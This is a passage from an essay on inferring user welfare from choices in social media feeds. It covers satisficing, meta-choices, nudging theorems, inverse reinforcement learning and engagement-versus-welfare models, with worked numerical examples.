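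Bernheim and Rangel discuss two other ways to decide which choices count. One is to keep choices that are coherent with each other and drop isolated anomalies. But this user's choices from alphabetical lists are coherent, as are her choices from reversed lists, and the two groups imply opposite rankings of a and c. The other is to follow what she does most often. If the app nearly always lists posts alphabetically, she nearly always picks a over c, so this rule's ranking would reflect the company's default layout rather than her welfare. Bernheim and Rangel point out that there are many ways to count how often a person meets a situation, and that a rare situation may be the one in which she chooses best.

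### Choices between choices

A user might be able to settle the conflict herself through what economists call a meta-choice. Suppose she watches short clips every night, but one morning she sets the app to show her only long articles that evening. The morning setting might seem to show which of her choices should count.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that meta-choices, or choices between choices, can't settle which of two conflicting choices to trust. Suppose a person picks x over y at the moment of consumption but would have picked y over x the day before. She would have to make the meta-choice the day before or earlier, so she too would be making it at a distance from the reward. An analyst who relies on it therefore assumes that choices made at a distance deserve more trust than choices made in the moment, which is the question the meta-choice was meant to settle.

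Any meta-choice is another choice situation, and adding a situation to the domain can only remove comparisons from P*. To gain any, the analyst must also delete the original choice that was rejected in the meta-choice. That means trusting the meta-choice more than the original, and choices alone can justify this only through a further choice between the two. That choice needs the same justification, and so on without end. Each new meta-choice could also reverse the one before it.

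Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, avoids the regress by proposing that a choice counts if the person says, at the time of the evaluation, that she would want herself to repeat it. In his example, Norah picks an apple for next week, but when the day comes she picks a Snickers. A week later she says that she would want to choose the Snickers in either situation, so the Snickers is better for her by her judgment at that time.

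Ferreira can stop there because he treats one moment as decisive, partly because he claims that respecting people's sovereignty means respecting the choices they want respected. That is a moral argument, and Bernheim and Rangel's regress shows only that choices alone can't supply the stopping point. Ferreira accepts that self-reports are fallible and that framing can affect them too.

### More data, fewer comparisons

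Rubinstein and Salant object that P* typically ranks few options and ranks even fewer as the data grow. P* ranks x above y only if a person never chooses y when x is available. A new observation of her choosing y over x therefore removes that ranking, and no later observation can restore it.

Suppose the user is tired one evening, her standard falls, and she opens d because it is at the top of the list. If the data include that evening, P* no longer ranks any post above d. If the record is long enough to include every order, the lowest standard she ever applies determines how much P* can rank. An accidental tap has the same effect as a tired evening, and a log of thousands of sessions will contain many of both.

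Bernheim's first reply is that a partial answer is often useful. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) considers someone who will accept various amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on the frame. We can conclude that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her and accept the remaining ambiguity. This is a reasonable way to handle conflicts like the one Infante and colleagues describe in an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had received a mug and could sell it back put a median value of $7.12 on it, while students choosing between a mug and money put it at $3.12. It is hard to call either figure irrational. If a single person gave both answers, an analyst could still conclude that she would be better off with the mug than with $2.

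Unfortunately, posts have no prices. The same answer for a feed is "one of the ten good-enough posts", and the company knew that already.

His other reply is to delete suspect choices. That works for the accidental tap, which wasn't really a choice of d. It also works for the tired evening, because she stopped at d without seeing a or c, and on other days she has read d and then opened one of them. Deletion helps much less with a and c, for the reason given above. In any case, Bernheim and Rangel never expected P* to work on a record of everything a person does, with nothing deleted. They write that inconsistencies across all conceivable situations might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide".

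### Is there a hidden preference?

In the example, c is better for the user than a by assumption, although none of her choices from these lists shows this. Economists disagree about whether an analyst may assume such a ranking. *Preference Identification* (2018) describes one view, that preferences are just choices, so it is meaningless to speak of a person's preference between two things she never chooses between. Economists who hold this view might say the same of two posts that the user never weighs against each other.

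Rubinstein and Salant instead assume that each person has an underlying ranking that reflects her welfare, and that some mental process distorts this ranking when she chooses. The analyst states a hypothesis about the process and works out which rankings could have produced the data. They argue that we can't interpret conflicting choices without such a hypothesis, and that P* can mislead even when choices agree.

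In their example of that, with dishes in place of letters, a woman ranks four dishes twice. She first answers soup, curry, pasta, salad, and later salad, curry, pasta, soup. She puts curry above pasta both times, so P* does too. But suppose her mistakes follow a pattern: if she reverses two dishes that are far apart in her true ranking, she also reverses everything between them. Then her first answer can't be her true ranking, because her second puts salad above soup, and a mistake that large should also have put pasta above curry. The ranking soup, pasta, curry, salad fits both answers if she swapped two neighbors the first time and reversed everything the second time. The only other ranking that fits also puts pasta above curry, contrary to P*.

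The conclusion is valid, but it depends entirely on the assumed pattern of mistakes, and Bernheim objects to this dependence. Many processes can produce the same choices, as satisficing and maximizing do in the alphabetical feed, but they often have opposite implications for welfare.

His main example is a person who plans to save but spends when the time comes. One economist says her true preference is the patient one and the pull of immediate rewards distorts it. Another says she truly cares less about the future, and anxiety about distant prospects makes her overrate its importance when she plans. Both accounts fit every choice she makes and make the same predictions, so testing them against more choices can't show which is right.

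Rubinstein and Salant offer a partial answer, in which an analyst starts with several hypotheses, rejects those inconsistent with the data, and keeps every ranking that fits at least one of the remaining hypotheses. This is more cautious than relying on a single theory, but the result still depends on which hypotheses the analyst starts with.

*On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models* (2024) illustrates how much such assumptions can contribute. It studies models in which people first narrow their options and then choose among those left, using data with ten alternatives, which make 45 possible comparisons. Ordinary rational choice revealed about 62% of them. For the two-stage models, most of the revealed comparisons came from an added requirement on how many options people consider, such as that they make at least one comparison before choosing, and far fewer came from the consistency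 conditions that define the models. That requirement is doubtful for a satisficer, because a user who opens the first post she reads has compared it only with her own standard.

*Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) notes that several models of boundedly rational choice are indistinguishable from models of rational choice. But it also shows that price changes are enough to identify welfare in its own model of choice between two options. So the right kind of variation can sometimes reveal welfare when a larger number of similar choices cannot.

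Evidence about how people choose can also help, especially when they satisfice. Bernheim doubts that such evidence can show which of a person's motives are her preferences, because that is largely a question of labels. He is more optimistic about finding out whether people understood their options. Whether the user read c before she opened a is a question of this second kind. The experiment in which students earned money for their provisional choices answered a similar question. But proof that she missed c doesn't establish that c was better for her. For that, we must also assume that she has a ranking and that her standard follows it.

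Bernheim prefers not to make this assumption, since even someone who just works through a checklist can choose consistently. But then why should anyone defer to choices that may reflect nothing deeper? Bernheim offers several reasons. Choice may be the best available sign of well-being, societies that respect it may serve their members better, and deciding for oneself may matter in its own right.

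His 2016 paper, which revises some of his earlier positions, puts more weight on judgment. People may combine the aspects of their experience into an overall verdict only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, so they may have no complete ranking beforehand. But each person is still the best judge of her own life. Bernheim separates direct judgments, about things people want for their own sake, from indirect ones, about the means of getting them. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers that it contains bananas. It actually contains pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. Her direct judgment about fruit is sound, but her indirect judgment about the boxes is mistaken, so the analyst should trust what she picks when the boxes are open.

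A headline is a closed box too, so a click on one is an indirect judgment about the article. Bernheim can therefore answer the complaint that he can't say whether c is better for the user than a. Her clicks don't show which is better, so the analyst should predict what she would choose if she knew what was in both posts. Bernheim allows survey answers and other non-choice evidence to help with that prediction.

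Infante and colleagues criticize "preference purification", the attempt to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. They doubt that this question always has an answer. They argue that the approach assumes an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how that agent forms its preferences. They place Rubinstein and Salant's approach in this program and regard Bernheim and Rangel's as similar, since deleting suspect choices also purifies the data. They call P* without deletions "rather unhelpful".

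Their central argument uses a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. Joe takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. SuperReasoner is an imagined person who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, memory and self-control. The position of the cake might still affect him. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. If his reasons don't determine which to choose, he makes no error by following his inclination to take whichever is in front. He could force himself to form a fixed preference, but it might be arbitrary, and it would be odd to say that Joe had it all along.

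A defender of hidden preferences might identify the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking, which many psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and largely supports it, so we have no reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences on its own.

The better reply is that some errors can be identified without any theory of the inner agent. The critics concede this for cases where energy suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake. Price ranks the tariffs objectively, however she sees them, just as amount ranked the sums of money in the satisficing experiments, but there is no such ranking for cake and fruit.

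The user with four posts still differs from Joe, because he can see both the cake and the fruit, while she never read c. One test, which none of these economists proposes in this form, would have her read both posts before choosing and vary which comes first. If she picks c in either order, the earlier conflict came from what she hadn't seen. Rubinstein and Salant would say that her choice uncovered a preference, and Bernheim would count it as an informed judgment without asking whether it existed beforehand. If she reads both and still opens whichever came first, her ignorance of c can't explain the effect, and her case is like Joe's.

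## What can be recovered from a user known to satisfice

Suppose a user has a hidden ranking that reflects her welfare, as Rubinstein and Salant assume, and we know that she satisfices. We then know how her ranking leads to her choices, so we can try to infer the ranking from her choices. How much of it we can recover depends mainly on her aspiration level. If that level changes from day to day, her choices can reveal the whole ranking, but if it never changes, they can't show which of the good-enough posts she ranks highest, however we rearrange the list.

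### Working back from choices

Rubinstein and Salant describe each decision procedure by a distortion function, D. For any welfare preference, D gives the set of rankings that a person's choices might fit if she followed that procedure. If she always picks the best option, D gives only her true ranking. The user with four posts ranks them c, a, b, d and reads an alphabetical list with perfect recall. For her, D gives three rankings, depending on her standard that day:

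| Posts that are good enough | Ranking her choices fit |
|---|---|
| none, or only c | c, a, b, d |
| c and a | a, c, b, d |
| c, a and b, or all four | a, b, c, d |

An analyst works backwards from the user's choices to her welfare preference. The data are one or more rankings, each fitting her choices in some set of circumstances, such as one day of the week. The analyst checks every possible welfare preference and keeps those for which D includes all the observed rankings. If none remain, the hypothesis about the user's procedure is wrong. If several remain, the analyst can conclude only what they have in common.

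In Rubinstein and Salant's first example, a man chooses from alphabetical lists of a, b and c. On Mondays his choices fit the ranking c, a, b, and on Fridays they fit a, c, b. P* leaves a and c unranked, because he sometimes picks each when the other is available. But suppose he satisfices with perfect recall and his standard can differ between days. On Mondays he passes over a, which comes first, and takes c, so a did not meet his standard. Either c met it, which makes c better than a, or no option did and he went back for the best one, which was c. On Fridays he takes a before he reaches c, so that choice doesn't show how he ranks c against a. The only welfare preference that fits both days is c, a, b, with a higher standard on Mondays.

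The general rule works on any observed ranking. From the top down, the options may all have been good enough as long as they appear in display order. The first option that breaks that order was not good enough, because the user skipped it for one displayed later. Everything ranked below it wasn't good enough either, since a satisficer ranks all good-enough options above the rest. Each of these rejected options is therefore worse than every option ranked above it.

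In the table's ranking a, c, b, d, the posts a and c are in alphabetical order, and b breaks it. So b and d were not good enough, a and c are both better than b, and b is better than d. We can't tell whether a is better than c.

Rubinstein and Salant prove that this rule recovers everything the data reveal about the user's ranking. If the rule never ranks two options both ways, satisficing with perfect recall can explain the data, and any ranking consistent with the rule's comparisons could be the true one. If it does, no ranking fits. For example, if the user had once opened d from a list of c and d, she must have skipped c, which would make d better than c and contradict her other choices. Data can therefore refute this version of satisficing, but not the version in which the reading order is unknown and can change each time.

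They also show that the answer is unique if and only if the data include at least one ranking whose top two options are in the reverse of display order. In that case the user rejected every option except the top one, and a satisficer with perfect recall ranks the options she rejected truthfully.

This solves the running example. When both a and c are good enough, the user's choices from alphabetical lists fit two welfare preferences: a, c, b, d and c, a, b, d. On a day when only c is good enough, her choices fit c, a, b, d. The top two are out of alphabetical order, so this must be her true ranking. If we only want to rank a and c, it is enough to see her open c once from a list in which a came first.

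### High standards, low standards and accidents

What an analyst can conclude here depends on the highest standard the user ever applied, whereas under P* it was limited by the lowest. An evening when she is so tired that every post passes adds no comparisons, but it doesn't remove any. Suppose ten posts in a feed of 40 usually pass, which leaves the 45 pairs among them unranked. If her standard sometimes rises until only three pass, and the app also varies the display order, only the three pairs among those posts stay unranked.

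Accidental taps are a bigger problem than tiredness. If the user taps d by mistake at the bottom of the full list, the rule ranks d above a, b and c. This contradicts her other choices, so no ranking fits all of them. Rubinstein and Salant suggest assigning probabilities to the distortions and looking for the ranking most likely to have produced the data.

The rule also means that a company learns nothing about a user's ranking from her choices if its feed already matches that ranking. Suppose her true ranking is a, b, c, d and the app lists the posts in that order. She opens the first available post every time, whatever her standard. Because she never skips a post, her choices fit all 24 possible rankings, and the company can't tell that its order is the right one. It learns something only when she passes over a post and opens a later one.

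Under other distortions too, choices are informative when they go against the effect of the presentation. Rubinstein and Salant consider a website that highlights some options in a special color, and assume that highlighting can only raise an option relative to those without it. If a customer picks a plain option over another, highlighted or not, the one she picked is better for her. If she picks a highlighted option over a plain one, we learn nothing. In another case, advertising multiplies a product's apparent value by the number of advertisements a person has seen for it. Someone who picks a product she has seen advertised once over one she has seen advertised three times must value it more than three times as much as the other.

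The satisficing rule never contradicts P*, unlike the ranking inferred for the woman who ranked four dishes twice. The rule ranks x above y only if some observed ranking does, and then P* doesn't rank y above x. However, P* can rank pairs that the rule doesn't, such as a and c when every list is alphabetical.

### When she can't go back

With no recall, a user who rejects every earlier post in the alphabetical list ends up with d, the last one, whether or not d is good enough. Her choices therefore never show whether it is, and we cannot determine its place in her welfare ranking however much data we collect.

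Among the other posts, x is better than y if some observed ranking has x above d and y below d, because x then passed and y did not. On the day a and c both pass, the user's choices fit the ranking a, c, d, b, so a and c are better than b. On the day only c passes, the choices fit c, d, b, a, so c is better than a. Together the two days rank the three posts c, a, b. But d could be anywhere in that ranking, so four welfare preferences remain possible, whereas perfect recall would leave one.

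Choices can sometimes show which fallback a person uses. The man in the Monday and Friday example can't be a satisficer with no recall. When he picks c from all three options on a Monday, neither a nor b has passed. From a list of only a and b, he should then end up with b, the last one he sees, but he picks a.

### A standard that never changes

Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, use the same framework but hold the aspiration level fixed and vary the display. They ask when a regulator could choose a good nudge, which is a change in presentation meant to improve people's choices without removing options. A company deciding how to order a feed for its users' benefit has the same problem.

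Suppose c and a are always the good-enough posts, so the user opens whichever of the two comes first. A user with the true ranking a, c, b, d would do exactly the same:

| True ranking | Choices from alphabetical lists fit | Choices from reversed lists fit |
|---|---|---|
| c, a, b, d | a, c, b, d | c, a, b, d |
| a, c, b, d | a, c, b, d | c, a, b, d |

Two users whose welfare preferences differ only among the good-enough options make the same choices under every display order. If ten posts are good enough, a user's choices are consistent with all 3,628,800 possible rankings of those posts.

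A display is optimal, in Benkert and Netzer's sense, if it leads to choices at least as good as any other display would, from every menu and for every welfare preference that still fits the data. They prove that some set of observations can identify an optimal display if and only if some set of observations can identify the person's welfare preference. No set of observations can identify this satisficer's welfare preference, so none can identify an optimal display. The alphabetical list is perfect for the second user in the table but makes the first user miss c, while the reversed list is perfect for the first user but not for the second.

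A regulator might settle for less and try to rule out bad displays. Benkert and Netzer show that even this is out of reach if the procedure has what they call the frame-cancellation property. Write d(≻, f) for the ranking that a person's choices fit when her welfare preference is ≻ and the display is f. The property is

d(d(≻, f₁), f₂) = d(≻, f₂), for every ≻, f₁ and f₂.

If we treat the ranking that fits a satisficing user's choices under one display as her welfare preference, and use it to predict her choices under a second display, the prediction matches what she actually does. The first display doesn't affect the prediction, because each new display order completely replaces the previous order among the good-enough options and leaves the order of the others unchanged.

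We therefore can't show that one display is worse than another. For any display, there is a ranking R that the user's choices under it fit. By frame cancellation, someone whose true ranking is R would behave exactly like our user under every display, so no data can rule out that R is our user's true ranking. If it is, that display causes no mistakes, and any display that changed her choices would make some of them worse.

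The order matters to the user because it determines whether she gets c. But the result means that a company can't learn from her choices alone which order serves her better, even if it tests every order on her. This remains true if the company is unsure how high her standard is, as long as the standard is fixed. Other information could help. For example, if surveys suggest that people like her prefer c, they give the company a reason to put c first.

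Several other procedures have the frame-cancellation property, including satisficing with no recall and always choosing the option marked as the default on a form with two options. Benkert and Netzer also describe a person who looks at every option but can't distinguish those of similar quality, and who chooses among them based on how they are displayed. If she can't tell her best few options apart but ranks the rest correctly, her choices are identical to those of a satisficer with perfect recall. So a user who reads all four posts closely and can't tell which of a and c is better leaves the same record as one who never reads c.

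When users follow a default, other people's choices can provide some of the missing information about their preferences. Goldin and Reck, whose work Benkert and Netzer discuss, look at people who choose against the default and so reveal a preference. If people who follow the default whatever it is have similar tastes to these people, an analyst can estimate what most of them would want. That assumption may well be false, since people who stick with defaults could differ in other ways.

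These results are consistent with the Monday and Friday example, where the standard changed. Benkert and Netzer allow for a changing standard by treating it as a part of the frame that the analyst can't see. The analyst can then identify a preference if, for each rival preference, the person sometimes makes a choice that no one with the rival preference would make. For example, on a day when only c passes, the person opens c even if a came first in the list, which someone who prefers a to c would never do. But if at least two posts pass every day, the analyst can't tell which of the best two the person prefers.

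The theorems above come from the 2015 working paper. The version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Benkert and Netzer (2018), still separates procedures whose choices can supply the information a nudge requires from those whose choices can't. *Nudging Does Not Necessarily Improve Decisions*, the University of Zurich's summary of the published article, puts satisficing in the second group and limited search in the first. Its example of limited search is a person who considers only the first three of five dishes on a menu and picks the best of them.

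### Two pages of results

Benkert and Netzer work through a case of limited search with four options on two pages. Suppose the app puts two posts on each page. The user opens the best available post on the first page, and turns to the second only if neither post on the first is available. She then opens the best one there. Posts keep their places when others are missing, so those on the second page never move to the first. Her true ranking is still c, a, b, d.

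If a and b are on the first page and c and d are on the second, the user's choices fit the ranking a, b, c, d. An analyst who knows that she compares only posts on the same page can conclude that a is better than b and c is better than d, but not that b is better than c. Six welfare rankings of the four posts are consistent with this. In one, a and b are the two best posts, and in another c and d are, so the analyst can't yet say which posts should be on the first page.

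Next the app puts a and d on the first page, and her choices fit a, d, c, b. Now a is better than d, and c is better than b. Four welfare preferences fit both sets of choices:

- a, c, b, d
- a, c, d, b
- c, a, b, d
- c, a, d, b

The possible rankings differ on which post is best, but a and c are the top two in all of them. The analyst can therefore find the best display without knowing the user's full ranking. The app should put a and c on the first page, where the user will compare them and open c.

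The second display deliberately combined the better post from the first page with the worse post from the second. If the user had preferred d to a, the best pair would have been c and d. If she had preferred a to d but b to c, it would have been a and b. Benkert and Netzer generalize this design and show that two displays are enough unless both pages hold the same odd number of options, in which case three are needed.

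Using two displays takes more than two clicks, because for each display the analyst must know the whole ranking that the user's choices fit. With 40 posts, the analyst can find this ranking by removing each post after she picks it, which takes 39 choices per display. Limited search is also an unusually easy case. Some other procedures that eventually reveal the welfare preference can require as many displays as one less than the number of possible rankings, which means 23 displays for four posts and more than 3.6 million for ten.

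Satisficers and limited searchers both miss c because they stop too early. But a limited searcher compares everything on a page, so the app can get them to compare any two posts by putting both on the same page. No arrangement makes a satisficer compare two posts that are both good enough. A company that wants to learn from its users' choices therefore has to know whether they are satisficing or doing a limited search, and real users probably do some of each.

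### How much the assumption contributes

The conclusions so far depend on the assumed procedure. Suppose the man whose choices fit c, a, b on Mondays and a, c, b on Fridays reads the list from the bottom up instead. His Friday choices are now the informative ones. He passes over c to reach a, so a is better than c. On Mondays he stops at c because it is good enough. The only welfare preference that fits is a, c, b. The inferred ranking of a and c has reversed, although the data are the same and he is still a satisficer with perfect recall.

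Rubinstein and Salant also study a third hypothesis, in which people look at everything but sometimes swap two adjacent options in their true ranking. If the man is one of these people, his true ranking could be either c, a, b or a, c, b, so we can't tell whether a or c is better for him.

This matters for feeds, whose logs don't record the order of reading. The rule can also fail if dull posts lower the user's standard during a single search. She may then open a post worse than one she skipped earlier, and if she doesn't scroll back, the rule will wrongly rank the later post higher.

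More data need not settle which hypothesis is right, as in Bernheim's example of the person who plans to save and then spends. Benkert and Netzer give a case in which either of two hypotheses alone would identify a person's preference, but no amount of data will if both are possible. However, a procedure that identifies preferences still does so after the analyst adds the possibility that the person is fully rational.

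### Why simplicity doesn't help

A general form of this problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, an area of AI in which a program uses a person's behavior to infer her reward function, a numerical description of what she is trying to achieve. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever procedure turns R into behavior (much like a distortion function). They assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and ask which pairs of p and R could produce that behavior.

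If there are no restrictions on the planner, which maps a reward function to behavior, every reward function is compatible with what the user does. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs the observed behavior. Such a pair is clearly implausible, so the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the data.

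Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three silly explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- She gets a reward for doing exactly what she does, and she maximizes it.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst action.

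Each of these explanations takes only a few lines of code on top of a description of the user's behavior. No explanation made up of a planner and a reward function can be much shorter than that description, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behavior.

A related argument reverses both parts of any sensible pair, so that the person wants the opposite and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the behavior is the same, and the program is barely longer. In the example of the four posts, the user might rank them c, a, b, d from best to worst and open the first one that is good enough. Or she might rank them d, b, a, c and open the first one that is bad enough, or the worst if none is. Nobody would believe the second account, but no click could refute it, and it is about as simple as the first.

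Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account is more complex than the silly ones, though this part is a conjecture supported by examples. A full account of someone's biases would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, so an account has to include many judgments that can't be determined from the behavior.

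One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the true account of a person is the shortest program. The paper replies that in any reasonable language, operations such as reversing a sign are short, though it notes that nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable". Still, it would be strange to rely on a language designed to give the right answer, since its designer would already have to know that answer.

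If a system maximizes a reward function only because it fits a user's behavior, the user could lose at least half as much as she would from the worst possible mistake.

This is consistent with Rubinstein and Salant, who get definite answers because they consider one procedure at a time, or a short list of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such a list can't be derived from behavior and a preference for simple explanations alone. It also requires what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People routinely make such assumptions about each other, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

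An analyst can test whether a user's choices fit satisficing with perfect recall, but has to make the normative assumption that her standard follows her welfare. The tests can't check this assumption, because a user who looks for posts that are bad for her would pass all of them.

Even settling on a procedure may not be enough to determine a person's welfare. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) considers three models of imperfect choice. For each one, several versions of the model can usually explain a person's choices from every possible menu, so the analyst has to decide which version to use for judging the person's welfare.

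### Random orders and random standards

Many companies also have data on how often people choose each option. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, study a satisficer whose tastes and standard are fixed but who searches in a random order. If the order can follow any pattern, the model fits every possible set of choice frequencies, so they also assume that each option on a menu has some chance of being the first one she looks at.

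This makes the good-enough options easy to recognize. Each has some chance of being chosen from every menu that includes it, because she sometimes sees it first. On any given menu, she chooses each of the other options either always or never. An analyst who knows the choice frequencies on all menus can recover which options are good enough, the ranking of the rest, and how often she comes to each good-enough option before the others. The analyst again cannot recover the ranking among the good-enough options.

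In their numerical example, a and b are good enough and c is not. The person sees a before b 3/8 of the time, so she chooses a 3/8 of the time and b 5/8 of the time. An analyst who fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to these frequencies would score b about half a point above a. But she chooses b more often only because she sees it first more often, and a could be much better for her. These frequencies would also fit a person who considers everything and is indifferent between a and b.

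Choices reveal more when the standard varies at random than when the search order does. In *Satisficing with a variable threshold*, Kovach and Ülkü (2020) model a person who draws a standard at random each time, searches the options in a fixed order, takes the first that passes, and chooses nothing if none does. Her choices generally reveal only part of her preferences, but in a special case their frequencies identify both her ranking and her search order.

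Some invented numbers show how this is possible. Suppose a user opens a 60% of the time when it is the only post on offer, and opens c 80% of the time when c is the only one. Her standard doesn't depend on what is on offer, so c must be better because it meets her standard more often. If both are on offer and she reads a first, she will open a 60% of the time, c 20% of the time and nothing otherwise. If she reads c first, she will open c 80% of the time and never open a. We can therefore infer her reading order as well as her preference from the frequencies, which would settle the case of the man who might have been reading from the bottom up. The calculation fails if her standard depends on the menu, for example because she expects more from a longer list.

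*Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) considers a population of satisficers who agree on the value of each option but have different standards and search orders. An analyst who sees only how many people chose each option can put limits on how standards are distributed, even without knowing the search orders. But this assumes that people agree on the options' values, and users surely disagree about the value of posts in a feed.

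### Attention that depends on price

Price changes can also reveal welfare. In *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, each consumer considers a product only if its price is below her personal threshold, and then buys it if she prefers it to keeping her money. Thresholds differ, but everyone has the same preferences. As the price rises, some people stop buying only because they have stopped paying attention. But if some people pay attention at every price, sales reach zero only when the product is no longer worth its price. The price at which sales reach zero therefore shows what the product is worth to everyone, including the people who stopped paying attention at lower prices.

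The same sales figures may also fit a population of rational consumers with different tastes, and the two explanations can imply very different welfare losses. In the paper's example, everyone takes the product when it is free, and the share of buyers falls steadily to zero at $3. Suppose the price rises from $1 to $2. A third of consumers buy at neither price and lose nothing. Another third buy at both prices and lose $1 each. The loss to the remaining third, who stop buying, depends on the explanation. If they are rational and have different tastes, each loses less than $1, because they stopped buying when the price passed what the product was worth to them. If they stopped paying attention, the product was worth at least $3 to each of them, so each loses at least $2.

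The average loss across everyone is $0.50 under the first explanation and at least $1 under the second. The larger figure assumes that all consumers value the product equally, so the estimate of one person's loss depends partly on what other people bought. The paper calls this "philosophically unappealing" and recommends checking such results, where possible, with experiments that observe the same person under different conditions.

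## Temptation, regret and what users would endorse

The user with four posts opens a from the alphabetical list. That evening a friend tells her about c. She would rather have seen c, but she wouldn't have spent longer looking for it. Before we can say whether her click misrepresents her welfare, we have to separate three things she might endorse:

- the item she chose, which was a
- her rule of taking the first post that is good enough
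- the system that put a above c

She would swap the item, keep the rule and probably change the system.

This can be reasonable. Suppose a is worth 6 to her and c is worth 8, and each further post she reads takes effort worth 1.5. To reach c she would have to read both b and c, so she would spend 3 in effort to gain 2. Given the order of the list, stopping at a was the better choice. But if the app had listed c first, she would have got the 8 with no more effort than she spent on a.

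Her click is therefore good evidence that opening a was better for her than looking further, but it is no evidence that a is better than c. If a ranking model places posts like a higher because of the click, it uses evidence for the first comparison as if it were evidence for the second. The effort of looking further justified stopping at a, but only the user has to make that effort, and the app could have spared her it by moving c to the top.

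She didn't know what c was worth when she stopped, so she would have to judge her rule by how it works out over many evenings. If the posts she misses are usually worth 12, she is giving up 6 to save 3. Her standard is then too low, and she may stop endorsing the rule once she finds out.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) draws a similar distinction for recommended outings, which it studies with simulated travelers. One test is whether an outing is likely to be worth the trip after travel costs, and another is regret, the gap between that outing and the best one available. An outing can pass the first test and fail the second, as option *a* does here, because it is worth opening but worth 2 less than *c*. The regret measure includes the cost of traveling to each place but not the effort of finding out about it, so someone can have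 regret in this sense without having chosen badly.

According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users of social media, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones. These people may use social media so much because the algorithm suits them better, or they may just have got used to it.

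Approval may also depend on how a system learns what people want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview with them, 29% preferred the baseline feed and 23% had no preference. Among people who instead stated their wishes through a structured manual process, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% the baseline. In *Alexandria* (2025), people who could choose which values a feed should promote often asked for more knowledge, usefulness and wisdom. These are judgments about whole systems, and a person who wants a wiser feed can still be happy with a silly post she opened.

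### Settling and giving in

A satisficer misses c because she stops before she reaches it, whereas a tempted user may know all about c, believe it would be better for her, and open a anyway. Of the four premises for reading a click as evidence of welfare, the tempted user's click may violate only the one about endorsement. A satisficer only needs the app to show her c first, but a tempted user needs help resisting a.

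Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a user as two decision-makers who share control. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the user's real ones. The user goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

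- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do with the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which they call its "moreishness".

If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she leaves.

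A visit therefore has two phases. Until system 2 has had enough, she consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. She then continues for as long as system 1 keeps responding, which is another p/(1 − p) items on average. She gets nothing from these and gives up W each time. Adding the two phases gives

welfare per visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

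If the first expression is negative, system 2 foresees this and she doesn't visit at all.

The company sees only the number of items. Suppose W = 1 and v̄ = 1.5, and the company tries out different kinds of content:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interests her for longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
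| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

The second and third rows look identical to the company because both lengthen the visit from five items to seven, but one raises her welfare by 1 and the other lowers it by 2. If the company keeps making the content more moreish, her visits get longer until they are worth nothing to her, and with any further increase she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero welfare. They suggest that this is why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

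Even without temptation, more engagement can mean less welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Engagement is a good guide to welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Some moreishness even makes the user better off if the content that appeals to system 1 is also more valuable to system 2.

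The model requires a judgment about which system's preferences count as the user's. Bernheim's objection about the person who plans to save and then spends applies here, because someone could argue that system 1 is the part of the user that enjoys life and system 2 is the part that worries too much. Asking her to choose between the two would start the regress of meta-choices. Kleinberg and colleagues openly adopt the long-run view as an assumption.

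### When temptation looks like satisficing

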